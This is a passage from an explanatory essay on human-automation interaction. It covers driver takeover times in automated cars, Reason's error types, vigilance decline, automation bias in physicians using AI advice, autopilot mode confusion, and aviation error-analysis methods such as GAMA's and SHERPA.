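| Skill-based | The best candidate for automation, if the sensors and feedback are reliable |
| Rule-based | A possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Use automation to organise and filter information |
| Expertise | Rely on human reasoning, with automation as an aid |

Reliable sensors matter as much as the type of task in deciding what to automate. Holding an aircraft's altitude and guiding a surgical instrument both depend on practised skill. Autopilots hold altitude better than people because they don't tire and their instruments measure the aircraft's state precisely. In 2014, surgical robots had no comparably reliable sensors, so surgeons still controlled them directly.

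Cummings uses "expertise" to mean what people gain from using their knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. When a US Airways A320 lost its engines in 2009, the captain had to decide whether to try for an airport or land on the Hudson River. The flight computers calculated the best gliding speed and helped hold the aircraft steady. Cummings uses the case to argue for dividing a task between person and machine instead of giving it all to one.

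She also wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was "for now" beyond computers. This is no longer true. AI models now write software, analyse data and plan projects, though not always to the standard expected of an employee. The order of difficulty has also partly reversed. The results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that a model may now reason well about a traffic problem after misreading the scene.

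Cummings's concern about sensors and uncertainty has held up better than her ranking of tasks. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she showed how a few pieces of tape could make a computer read a stop sign as a speed limit, and advised keeping people in the loop wherever uncertainty was likely. There is still a case for this because designers can't reliably predict which unfamiliar situations a model will get wrong, even though models can often reason about them. For example, a model may solve three versions of a question and fail the fourth. A designer should therefore compare the measured margins of the person and the machine on the task. If the machine has the larger margin, handing over to the person makes failure more likely.

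Partial automation can also make the person's share of the work harder. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, used European driving standards and training materials to count the behaviours a newly qualified driver needs. They sorted these by Rasmussen's levels:

| Level of behaviour | Manual driving | Partial automation (SAE Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
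| Skill-based | 128 | 114 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 81 |

The counts don't measure how difficult each behaviour is or how often a driver needs it, and the researchers had to infer some counts because few studies existed. But the counts are consistent with Bainbridge's argument about the work that automation leaves to people.

### Two hundred metres of warning

Drivers also need time to use their skills. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 300 metres during a 10-second warning. If its sensors detect a boundary only 200 metres ahead, the driver gets at most 200 ÷ 30 = 6.7 seconds of warning at that speed.

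The car may need most of that distance to stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres. To stop before the boundary if the driver doesn't respond, it has to start braking within 50 metres, or 1.7 seconds. If it waits 5 seconds for the driver, it has only 50 metres left and must brake three times as hard, at 9 metres per second squared, which is close to the most that tyres can manage on a dry road.

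Slowing down during the warning gives the driver more time. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the boundary, it takes 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres and arrives at 10 metres per second. The driver then has the full 10 seconds to prepare and an easier task when taking over at the lower speed. However, the car slows the traffic behind it at every warning, including false alarms. Designers could also limit the car to 20 metres per second from the start, so that 200 metres always gives the driver 10 seconds.

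### How long drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviewed 100 articles on handovers from automated cars. One of them collected 520 takeover cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, so 6.7 seconds looks generous by comparison.

But the review counts a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either before understanding what is happening on the road. Average times also hide the few drivers who take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020) likewise warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that a meta-analysis they worked on used average times and did not measure how well people took over.

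*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis, combined 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away. Age had no consistent effect. Conditions that raised the average time also tended to increase the differences between drivers, so a designer who allows the average time plus a second or two may still give many drivers too little time.

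Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-emergency handovers by having 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Some might have been faster in an emergency, so 25.7 seconds shows how long a person may choose to take, not necessarily how long they need. That figure is still relevant to planned handovers, where drivers have no obvious reason to hurry.

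People taking over from automation need longer to regain good control than to take their first action. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. Measurements of the car's movement and the drivers' eyes suggested that drivers needed about 15 seconds to resume control.

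At 30 metres per second, these times correspond to the following distances:

| Measure | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first deliberate action | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Resuming control in Merat and colleagues' simulator | About 15 s | 450 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 s | 771 m |

A car that detects the boundary at 200 metres gives enough time for an average first action, but too little for the other two.

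Experiments often give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning to take over, but the review cites evidence that this is too short for most of these drivers. It recommends predicting how long the driver will take and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. In the studies it compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the suggested warning left another 6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers about 260 metres in that total time. In one study, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the chosen limit. That buffer plus an average takeover would just fit into 200 metres, with no allowance for slower drivers.

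A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm. The right length also depends on what the car can predict. The simulator in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* gave drivers 45 seconds' notice of the planned end of an automated section, but only 8 seconds when something unexpected happened, such as a sensor failure. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 1,350 metres in 45 seconds, so one that can detect only what is within 200 metres would need a map or another source of information about where the section ends to give that much warning.

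Data from real roads suggest that the danger often continues after the driver takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

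This doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the systems would have, because the gap was already closing and braking takes time to reverse that, whoever is in control. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the drivers had also chosen the moment themselves, starting to brake or steer before the system switched off. A driver who has been reading and is suddenly asked to take over would have a harder task.

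### The driver's competence at the moment of handover

A handover moves the demand to a person without necessarily reducing it. Designers therefore have to assess how competent that person will be when asked to take over. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring, and a driver at SAE Level 3 may have been doing something else. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning, as it might at an undetected boundary. Drivers who had been searching for shapes on a screen near the gear lever took longer to regain control and left their lane more often than drivers who had only been reading road signs.

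Merat and Louw advise designers to define a successful response and to establish whether a driver can reasonably manage it in time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that found situations in which drivers could hardly ever regain stable control. Both studies recommended that the car stop itself in these situations without asking the driver to take over. In another study it cites, some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision, which a simple measure of takeover time would still count as a response.

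Suppose a car reaches the limit of what it can handle on 1 trip in 100, and 95% of drivers take over successfully in the time available. On 1 trip in 2,000, nobody will be in proper control. An automatic stop that works in 99% of those cases reduces this to 1 trip in 200,000. But that requires the car to keep enough distance to stop and to recognise that the driver has failed to take over, which is hard when the driver has grabbed the wheel without understanding the situation.

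Designers can build this reserve into the request. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which some drivers were allowed to sleep. The car raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave the driver 30 seconds to take over, then came to a standstill. A car could also check whether the driver is awake and looking at the road before making the request. If the driver isn't ready and the boundary is close, it is better for the car to start stopping at once.

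## Which human errors can be predicted

A driver may fail to take over from an automated car because they press the wrong pedal, forget a step or misunderstand what the car is doing. Designers can protect people from such errors only if they can foresee them. Norman thought they could, because human error is "just as predictable as system noise, perhaps more so".

Designers can often know what kind of error people will make and what conditions make it more frequent, but they can rarely know when it will happen. Norman's claim about predicting human error is reasonable if this is what prediction means. An engineer who designs a radio link has the same kind of knowledge. The engineer knows what corruption looks like (a 0 arrives as a 1), what makes it more common (distance or a weak transmitter) and roughly how often it happens. That is enough to choose an error-correcting code, even without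 knowing which bit of a message interference will corrupt.

Suppose a clerk types 200 account numbers a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. That makes about 50 errors in a year of 250 working days. If the errors are independent, the total will be between 36 and 64 in about 95% of years. On any one day, though, the chance of at least one error is only 18%. The company can't predict which days will have errors, but it can be confident that there will be errors for software to catch over the year.

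Real error rates are less steady than the clerk's. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) agree that regular factors govern which types of error to expect, but stress that errors depend on context. They also argue that "human error" is not a well-defined category, because people usually apply the label after an accident, when they already know the outcome. Designers can partly avoid this problem by predicting a specific behavior, such as how often a pilot types in a new altitude but forgets to press the button that makes the autopilot use it. Two observers can agree on that count even if they disagree about how many "human errors" the pilot made.

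One way to learn what kinds of errors people make, and under what conditions, is to ask them what went wrong. Norman recommended the example of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report their own errors. Its staff check the details and remove everything that could identify the person. No supervisor sees the reports, and Norman thought similar schemes in other industries had failed because reports went through management. Designers have improved cockpits by studying the patterns in these reports. However, the reports can't be used to calculate how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

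Human variability also differs from noise because it is sometimes useful. *Behind Human Error* and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) both make this point, and the second calls variability indispensable, saying that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Norman attributes this usefulness to people's skill at finding meaning in partial evidence, which helps them cope with surprises but can also lead them to a plausible misreading that is hard to correct. A designer who removes every opportunity to improvise may therefore prevent some recoveries as well as some errors.

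### Slips, lapses, mistakes and shortcuts

The psychologist James Reason classified errors using Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels, as van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. Slips and lapses usually occur in practised, skill-based work, while mistakes come from applying the wrong rule or reasoning from a wrong idea of how something works. People can also depart from a procedure on purpose.

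| Kind | What happens | Design feature that invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A person means to do the right thing but does another | Controls that look alike or sit side by side |
| Lapse | A person forgets a step | A task that seems finished before its last step |
| Mistake | A person carries out a wrong intention | An action whose effect changes without a clear sign |
| Deliberate shortcut | A person knowingly skips a safeguard | A safeguard that costs effort now and rarely seems to matter |

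The wheel and flap controls that Chapanis investigated made slips likely. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give good examples of lapses and mistakes. They asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on scheduled flights, and six were finishing their training on it. An observer sat behind each pilot, introduced planned events and recorded how the pilot responded.

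On 11 occasions, a pilot entered a new target, such as an altitude, but did not engage the autopilot mode that would act on it. In most cases the pilot had typed the target into one unit, and the button for the mode was on another panel. Five of the six trainees made this lapse, nine times in total, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, once each. A designer could have predicted the lapse from the layout, and an airline could have predicted that new pilots would make it more often.

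The pilots also had to say how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle setting engine power automatically. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. But below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, points out that pilots usually practise this manoeuvre at high speed, when pulling the throttles back also disconnects the autothrottle. The 16 pilots applied a rule they had learned at high speed to a low-speed case where it didn't work.

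The remedy depends on the type of error. Reshaping the throttles would not help a pilot who intends to do the wrong thing, and explaining the autothrottle again would not help one who reaches for the wrong lever.

### Foreseeable misuse

Someone who makes an error either fails to do what they intended or intends something that won't achieve their goal. *Misuse* means using a system in a way its designers have ruled out, and it is foreseeable if ordinary motives, such as saving time or avoiding boredom, make it likely. A deliberate shortcut is therefore misuse, even if it usually gives the person what they wanted.

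*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote in 2016 after trying the company's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. McNeill had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls, and he added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". A driver who sincerely believes the car can drive itself also stops watching the road, but because of a mistake about what the system can do. A clearer explanation would help only the driver who has misunderstood.

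The US road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, which might help drivers who misunderstood or forgot the rule. It also suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, which is better suited to people who know the rule and ignore it. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without any training, and that the regulator opened an investigation into it four months later.

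Observers can't always tell a deliberate shortcut from an unintended lapse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, some participants chose not to check unimportant work, while others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less.

Misuse can also reveal a problem with the job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought this showed how much people value their skill. Locking the switch would stop the misuse but leave the operators with even less practice at manual control.

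### Missing a rare signal

Some errors are common because automation has changed what people do. A person who supervises a reliable machine spends most of the time watching for faults that rarely occur. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals detected fewer of them as time passed, with a robust decline after the first half hour. Researchers call this the *vigilance decrement*.

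*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the long dispute over what causes the decrement. Much of the dispute relies on *signal detection theory*, which treats watching as a series of uncertain decisions. At each moment the observer has some amount of evidence, and reports a signal when it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence with a signal and without one, measured in standard deviations.

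Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold is 1 standard deviation above the average for no signal. With normally distributed evidence, the observer reports 84% of signals and raises a false alarm 16% of the time when there is none. Three different changes could reduce the share of signals reported to 69%:

| What changes | Signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The observer demands more evidence (threshold 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
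| Signals become harder to distinguish (d′ = 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| The observer stops attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting missed signals alone, so they also have to count false alarms. In early experiments, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate report that more recent work has questioned whether sensitivity falls, partly because many experiments produce too few false alarms to measure it well and partly because observers may have stopped paying attention.

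Designers can act before this dispute is settled. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A rota with breaks is therefore a better safeguard than an instruction to "stay alert".

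Drivers of automated cars show a similar decline. Rice University (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers monitored the road from a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked for them. After 40 minutes, their ability to react to hazards the car couldn't detect had fallen by as much as 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). The wording suggests that 21% was the largest drop rather than a typical one. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) later found that drivers' vigilance declines more severely during automated driving than during manual driving.

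The half-hour figure doesn't apply exactly to every job. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in driving experiments. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decline doesn't always appear and may be easier to see in a group than in an individual. Designers can predict that a team of operators will miss more signals late in a long watch, but not which operator will miss one.

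### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* causes two types of error. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation from the system. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system's users trusted its figures even though hundreds of simultaneous thefts were much less likely than a software fault.

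Reliable automation encourages this bias because checking rarely seems worthwhile. If a system is wrong in 1 case out of 50, someone who checks every case will find nothing wrong in the other 49. Relying on the system is often sensible, but it is hard to know when to stop relying on it.

The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator came close to an error of omission when the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, failed during their approach. The main display removed the relevant symbols but gave no prominent warning. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. Designers should expect people to overlook an alert that consists of something disappearing.

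An experiment on errors of commission is useful only if it records what people would have decided without the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported the answer and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

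In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI model's was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The citations were meant to help physicians check the advice, but they also made some wrong advice more convincing.

This comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the reversals. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing sources at random, and a physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change an answer. The numbers are also small. Given this result, though, designers should test how users respond to wrong advice that comes with apparently good evidence.

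*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

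If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted drop on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone or only missed the help the other group received. The dermatology study is better evidence of harm because it recorded each physician's own answer first.

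A display can reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light would protect less against an error that all the models shared.

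In ordinary use, automation bias may look rare because wrong advice is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings of tissue samples with AI assistance. Pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI model was wrong in only 120 readings, so they made this error in 10% of the readings where it was possible. The 0.2% rate describes the harm at this level of AI accuracy, but the 10% rate is more useful for predicting what would happen if the model became less accurate, for example at a new hospital.

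Designers can be confident that some people will follow wrong advice from an automated system, but researchers know less about what makes this error more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reviews earlier findings on time pressure and concludes that its effect may depend on the task. Designers therefore have less reason to be confident that giving people more time would prevent the error.

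### Not knowing which mode is active

A *mode* is a setting that changes what a system does or how it responds to a control. In a *mode error*, someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Modern autopilots make these errors more likely because they combine several modes and can switch between them without a command from the pilot.

Sarter and Woods tested this with the Boeing 737's approach mode, which steers the aircraft along radio beams towards the runway. Once the autopilot had locked on to the beams, they asked the 20 pilots how they would disengage the mode if air traffic control told them to change heading and altitude to avoid another aircraft. Three methods would have worked:

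- pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles
- switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, which display steering guidance
- retuning the navigation radio

Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't. The most common wrong answer, from six pilots, was to press the approach button again. Five thought they could select another vertical mode, such as altitude hold.

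In their discussion, Sarter and Woods give a different figure, saying that 14 pilots suggested at least one ineffective method. The two figures agree if the seven pilots who knew no working method also suggested wrong ones, but Sarter and Woods don't say whether this happened. A careful summary is that 13 of the 20 pilots knew at least one working method, and that many might have lost time trying an ineffective one first.

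Javaux explains that selecting altitude hold seemed reasonable because, in most phases of flight, pressing its button engages it whatever vertical mode is active. During an approach, the autopilot blocks the change because the aircraft is near the ground. Like the reverser lock on the A320 at Warsaw, this protection is useful in some situations but obstructs the pilot in others.

The 737's display added to the confusion. Javaux found that it never named the "level change" mode, so pilots had to infer it from other labels. Sometimes it read "ALT HOLD" while vertical navigation, a different mode, was still engaged. He proposed measuring a task's complexity by the mental resources a pilot needs to perform it well, including the conditions to check and the exceptions to remember. He reports that predictions from this approach closely matched what pilots did. This is encouraging, but he set out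 to explain results he already knew, and predicting errors on a new aircraft would be a harder test.

Sarter and Woods used a simulator without time pressure and mostly tested whether pilots knew what to do, so their results show how many pilots were liable to get the mode wrong but not how often this happens in flight. The aircraft is also an old design, though van Paassen and colleagues still described mode confusion as common in 2024. They blamed the number of modes and the complicated conditions for switching between them.

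### Losing skill

Bainbridge thought that people who stop controlling a process by hand lose knowledge as well as manual skill. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used, and classroom learning without practical exercises may never become usable. She warned that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

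Her evidence for how quickly operators lose skill is weak. She cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. These studies compare different people, so they show that skill is valuable but not how quickly it fades. A direct test would measure the same operators before and after months of supervising an automated system, and compare them with colleagues who had kept practising.

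Sarter and Woods's results fit the idea that people are good at what they do often, but can't show that anyone has forgotten anything. All 14 experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while five of the six trainees couldn't describe how. But many experienced pilots struggled with rare events. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." That pilot had never had the knowledge, so a refresher course that assumed otherwise might have missed the gap. Surveys would miss it too, because people can't report gaps they are unaware of.

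Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

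### The tasks that automation leaves to people

These weaknesses are the basis of Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the tasks they are least suited to, a problem that the obvious remedies don't remove.

An alarm can help a supervisor notice a rare fault, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank starts to leak, a controller may pump in more liquid and keep the level normal until the pump can no longer match the leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and "fail obviously".

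She thought that checking a computer's decisions could be impossible even for an attentive person. A computer may consider more factors than a person can, and faster, so the person can only judge whether its decision seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person has no sound basis for judging its decisions.

Bainbridge's argument goes too far for tasks in which an answer is easier to check than to find. A dispatcher may be unable to work out the shortest route for 50 deliveries but can easily see that a proposed route crosses a closed bridge. The argument applies best where checking takes the same knowledge as doing the task, as it often does in diagnosis.

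Her advice on who should respond to a failure depends on how much time there is. If the response can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they gain time to think. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the process.

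### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If Bainbridge is right, the more work a system does, the worse people should cope when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Several of them had earlier combined the results of 18 studies. They found that as the degree of automation increased, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they knew less about the state of the system and performed worse when the automation failed.

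In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that this result applied to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students, and one of the four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. In those four studies, the degree of automation had no consistent relationship with routine performance and none with the other measures reported, such as workload. These findings of no relationship are weaker evidence than they look, because the method counted statistically insignificant differences as no difference, and small studies often miss real effects.

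Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed nuclear power plant crews followed procedures in a full control room simulator with different amounts of help from a computer. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and the researchers saw no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

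Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of real operators but rejected the conclusion. Their most important objection was that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as a computer recommending the wrong step, whereas in the experiment a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures kept working. Working procedures might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

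They also objected that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. The study did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect an effect. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them less involved.

Given the objection about the valve, the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the objection doesn't strengthen the original evidence, most of which still comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. A better test would give experienced crews different amounts of automation and then make the automation itself give wrong advice or stop.

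Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be safer overall. Suppose more automation cuts the rate of serious errors from 2% to 0.5% while the automation works, but raises it from 20% to 50% when the automation fails. The more automated system produces fewer serious errors in total as long as the automation fails in less than about 4.8% of cases. If an error during a failure does 100 times as much harm as one in normal operation, the limit falls to about 1 case in 2,000. To choose between the two systems, designers need to know how often the automation fails and how trained operators perform when it does.

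## Checking whether a design tolerates predictable errors

A reasonable standard for a design is that no single predictable error should cause serious harm without someone having a real chance to notice it and recover. That requires a signal the person is likely to notice, enough time, and an action that still works. The copilot at Shannon who pulled the wrong lever probably had no such chance, because the first clear sign of his error would have been the aircraft sinking onto the runway.

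### Roads designed for mistakes

Road engineers apply a similar standard, called *Safe System*. They accept that drivers will make mistakes and that the human body can withstand only so much force, so they try to design roads on which an ordinary mistake doesn't kill anyone. U.S. DOT's *What Is a Safe System Approach?*, a policy statement, limits this aim to "certain types and levels of human mistakes".

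A driver who misjudges a gap at a crossroads may be hit from the side at 50 mph, but if the driver makes the same mistake at a roundabout, the other traffic is moving at 15 to 25 mph. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 20 mph it has 16% of the energy it has at 50 mph. Vehicles' paths also cross in fewer places at a roundabout. *Roundabouts Save Lives* (2025), a Federal Highway Administration campaign factsheet, reports that roundabouts reduce intersection crashes that kill or injure by an average of 82%. The reduction at a particular junction will depend on what the roundabout replaces.

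Other features help drivers recover. A driver who drifts across a rumble strip hears and feels it, often in time to steer back. U.S. DOT estimates that strips on the centre line of two-lane rural roads can cut fatal and injury head-on crashes by as much as 64%. If the driver doesn't respond, a barrier may still catch the car. The National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and Operations* (2025) gives the example of wire-rope barriers that catch cars after their lane-keeping technology has failed.

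### GAMA's error analysis

Cockpit designers can apply the standard with the method in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body. GAMA's working group, which included Boeing, Garmin and Honeywell, recommended such a method after reviewing reports on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Aviation rules already required manufacturers to help crews manage errors, but the group knew of no industry guidance on how to analyse those errors. The method is voluntary, and the companies that wrote it will also use it.

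GAMA wants a specialist in human factors to lead the work, with pilots, system designers and safety engineers on the team. The accident at Shannon makes a convenient example of the steps:

1. *State the assumptions.* The crew are trained, rested and healthy, and make errors anyway. The aircraft starts the flight in working order.
2. *Break down the task.* To raise the flaps, the copilot has to hear the instruction, find the lever, move it and check that the flaps have responded. Mental steps count as well as physical ones.
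3. *List the possible errors.* The team compares each step with a fixed list of error types. One such list has 11, including leaving the step out, doing it too early or too late, moving a control the wrong way, using the wrong control and misreading information. The Shannon copilot used the wrong control.
4. *Judge the effect without any protection.* The team does this for every phase of flight. Raising the wheel lever in cruise does nothing, because the wheels are already up. On the ground, it can destroy the aircraft, which puts the error in the worst of five categories, Catastrophic.
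5. *Identify the protections.* These might block the error's effect, or help the crew to notice and correct it. The team has to show that each protection will be available and will work in the time the crew has, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
6. *Judge the effect again.* If the worst result in any phase is Major or lower, the design passes. "Major" can include a significant increase in the crew's workload, but the aircraft can still fly on and land safely. If the result is Hazardous or Catastrophic, the designers have to change something and repeat the analysis.

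Simulator or flight tests may then be necessary to find out whether the team has missed any errors.

The protections fall into four groups, and one of them does not affect the severity:

| What the protection does | Example | Lowers the severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the effect of the error | A lock that keeps the wheels down on the ground | Yes |
| Makes the error less likely | Controls with different shapes, or a guard over a switch | No |
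| Helps the crew notice and correct the error | An alert, an undo function or a check by the other pilot | Yes |
| Helps the crew manage an effect they can't fully undo | Controls that let the crew keep flying safely | Yes |

By this method, the shaped knobs that followed Chapanis's investigation would not lower the severity rating, because a pilot who pulls the wrong knob anyway gets the same result. This sensibly keeps prevention separate from tolerance. As an exception, if a manufacturer has tried every practicable protection and the result is still Hazardous or Catastrophic, it may argue that features such as shaped knobs make the error too unlikely to be reasonably expected in service. That argument depends on judgement, so a regulator should examine it especially closely.

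The failed safety lock at Shannon shows why the fifth step is to check whether a protection will be available. GAMA recommends analysing one crew error at a time, which keeps the work manageable but can miss pairs of errors that are dangerous only together. The airport shuttle similarly failed under a combination of conditions, which were dim light, a wet road and a slope.

The analysis is also less definite about errors that crews make while dealing with a failure. GAMA sets no acceptable severity for these, because if the failure alone is Hazardous, for example, the failure plus an error can't be anything less. Yet Bainbridge would expect people to perform worst at these moments. For such cases, the manufacturer relies instead on a rule that designs must minimise errors "that could create additional hazards".

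Analysts also have to decide which errors a design must tolerate. Under the US rule for large aircraft, manufacturers need not allow for malice, recklessness, threats or clumsy manual flying. A skipped procedure may still count if the screen's design contributed to it. The National Academies' road safety report calls for protection even for people who deliberately take risks. This broader standard makes more sense on roads than in a cockpit with two licensed pilots, because roads are open to almost everyone, including bystanders who have no say in a driver's choices.

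### What SHERPA and STPA add

GAMA lets the manufacturer choose the error list and mentions SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, as one option. The psychologist David Embrey introduced it in the 1980s. Analysts first classify each step of a task as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a choice between options. Each class has its own list of errors. For example, the list for actions includes doing something in the wrong direction, while the list for checks includes leaving out a check or checking the wrong thing.

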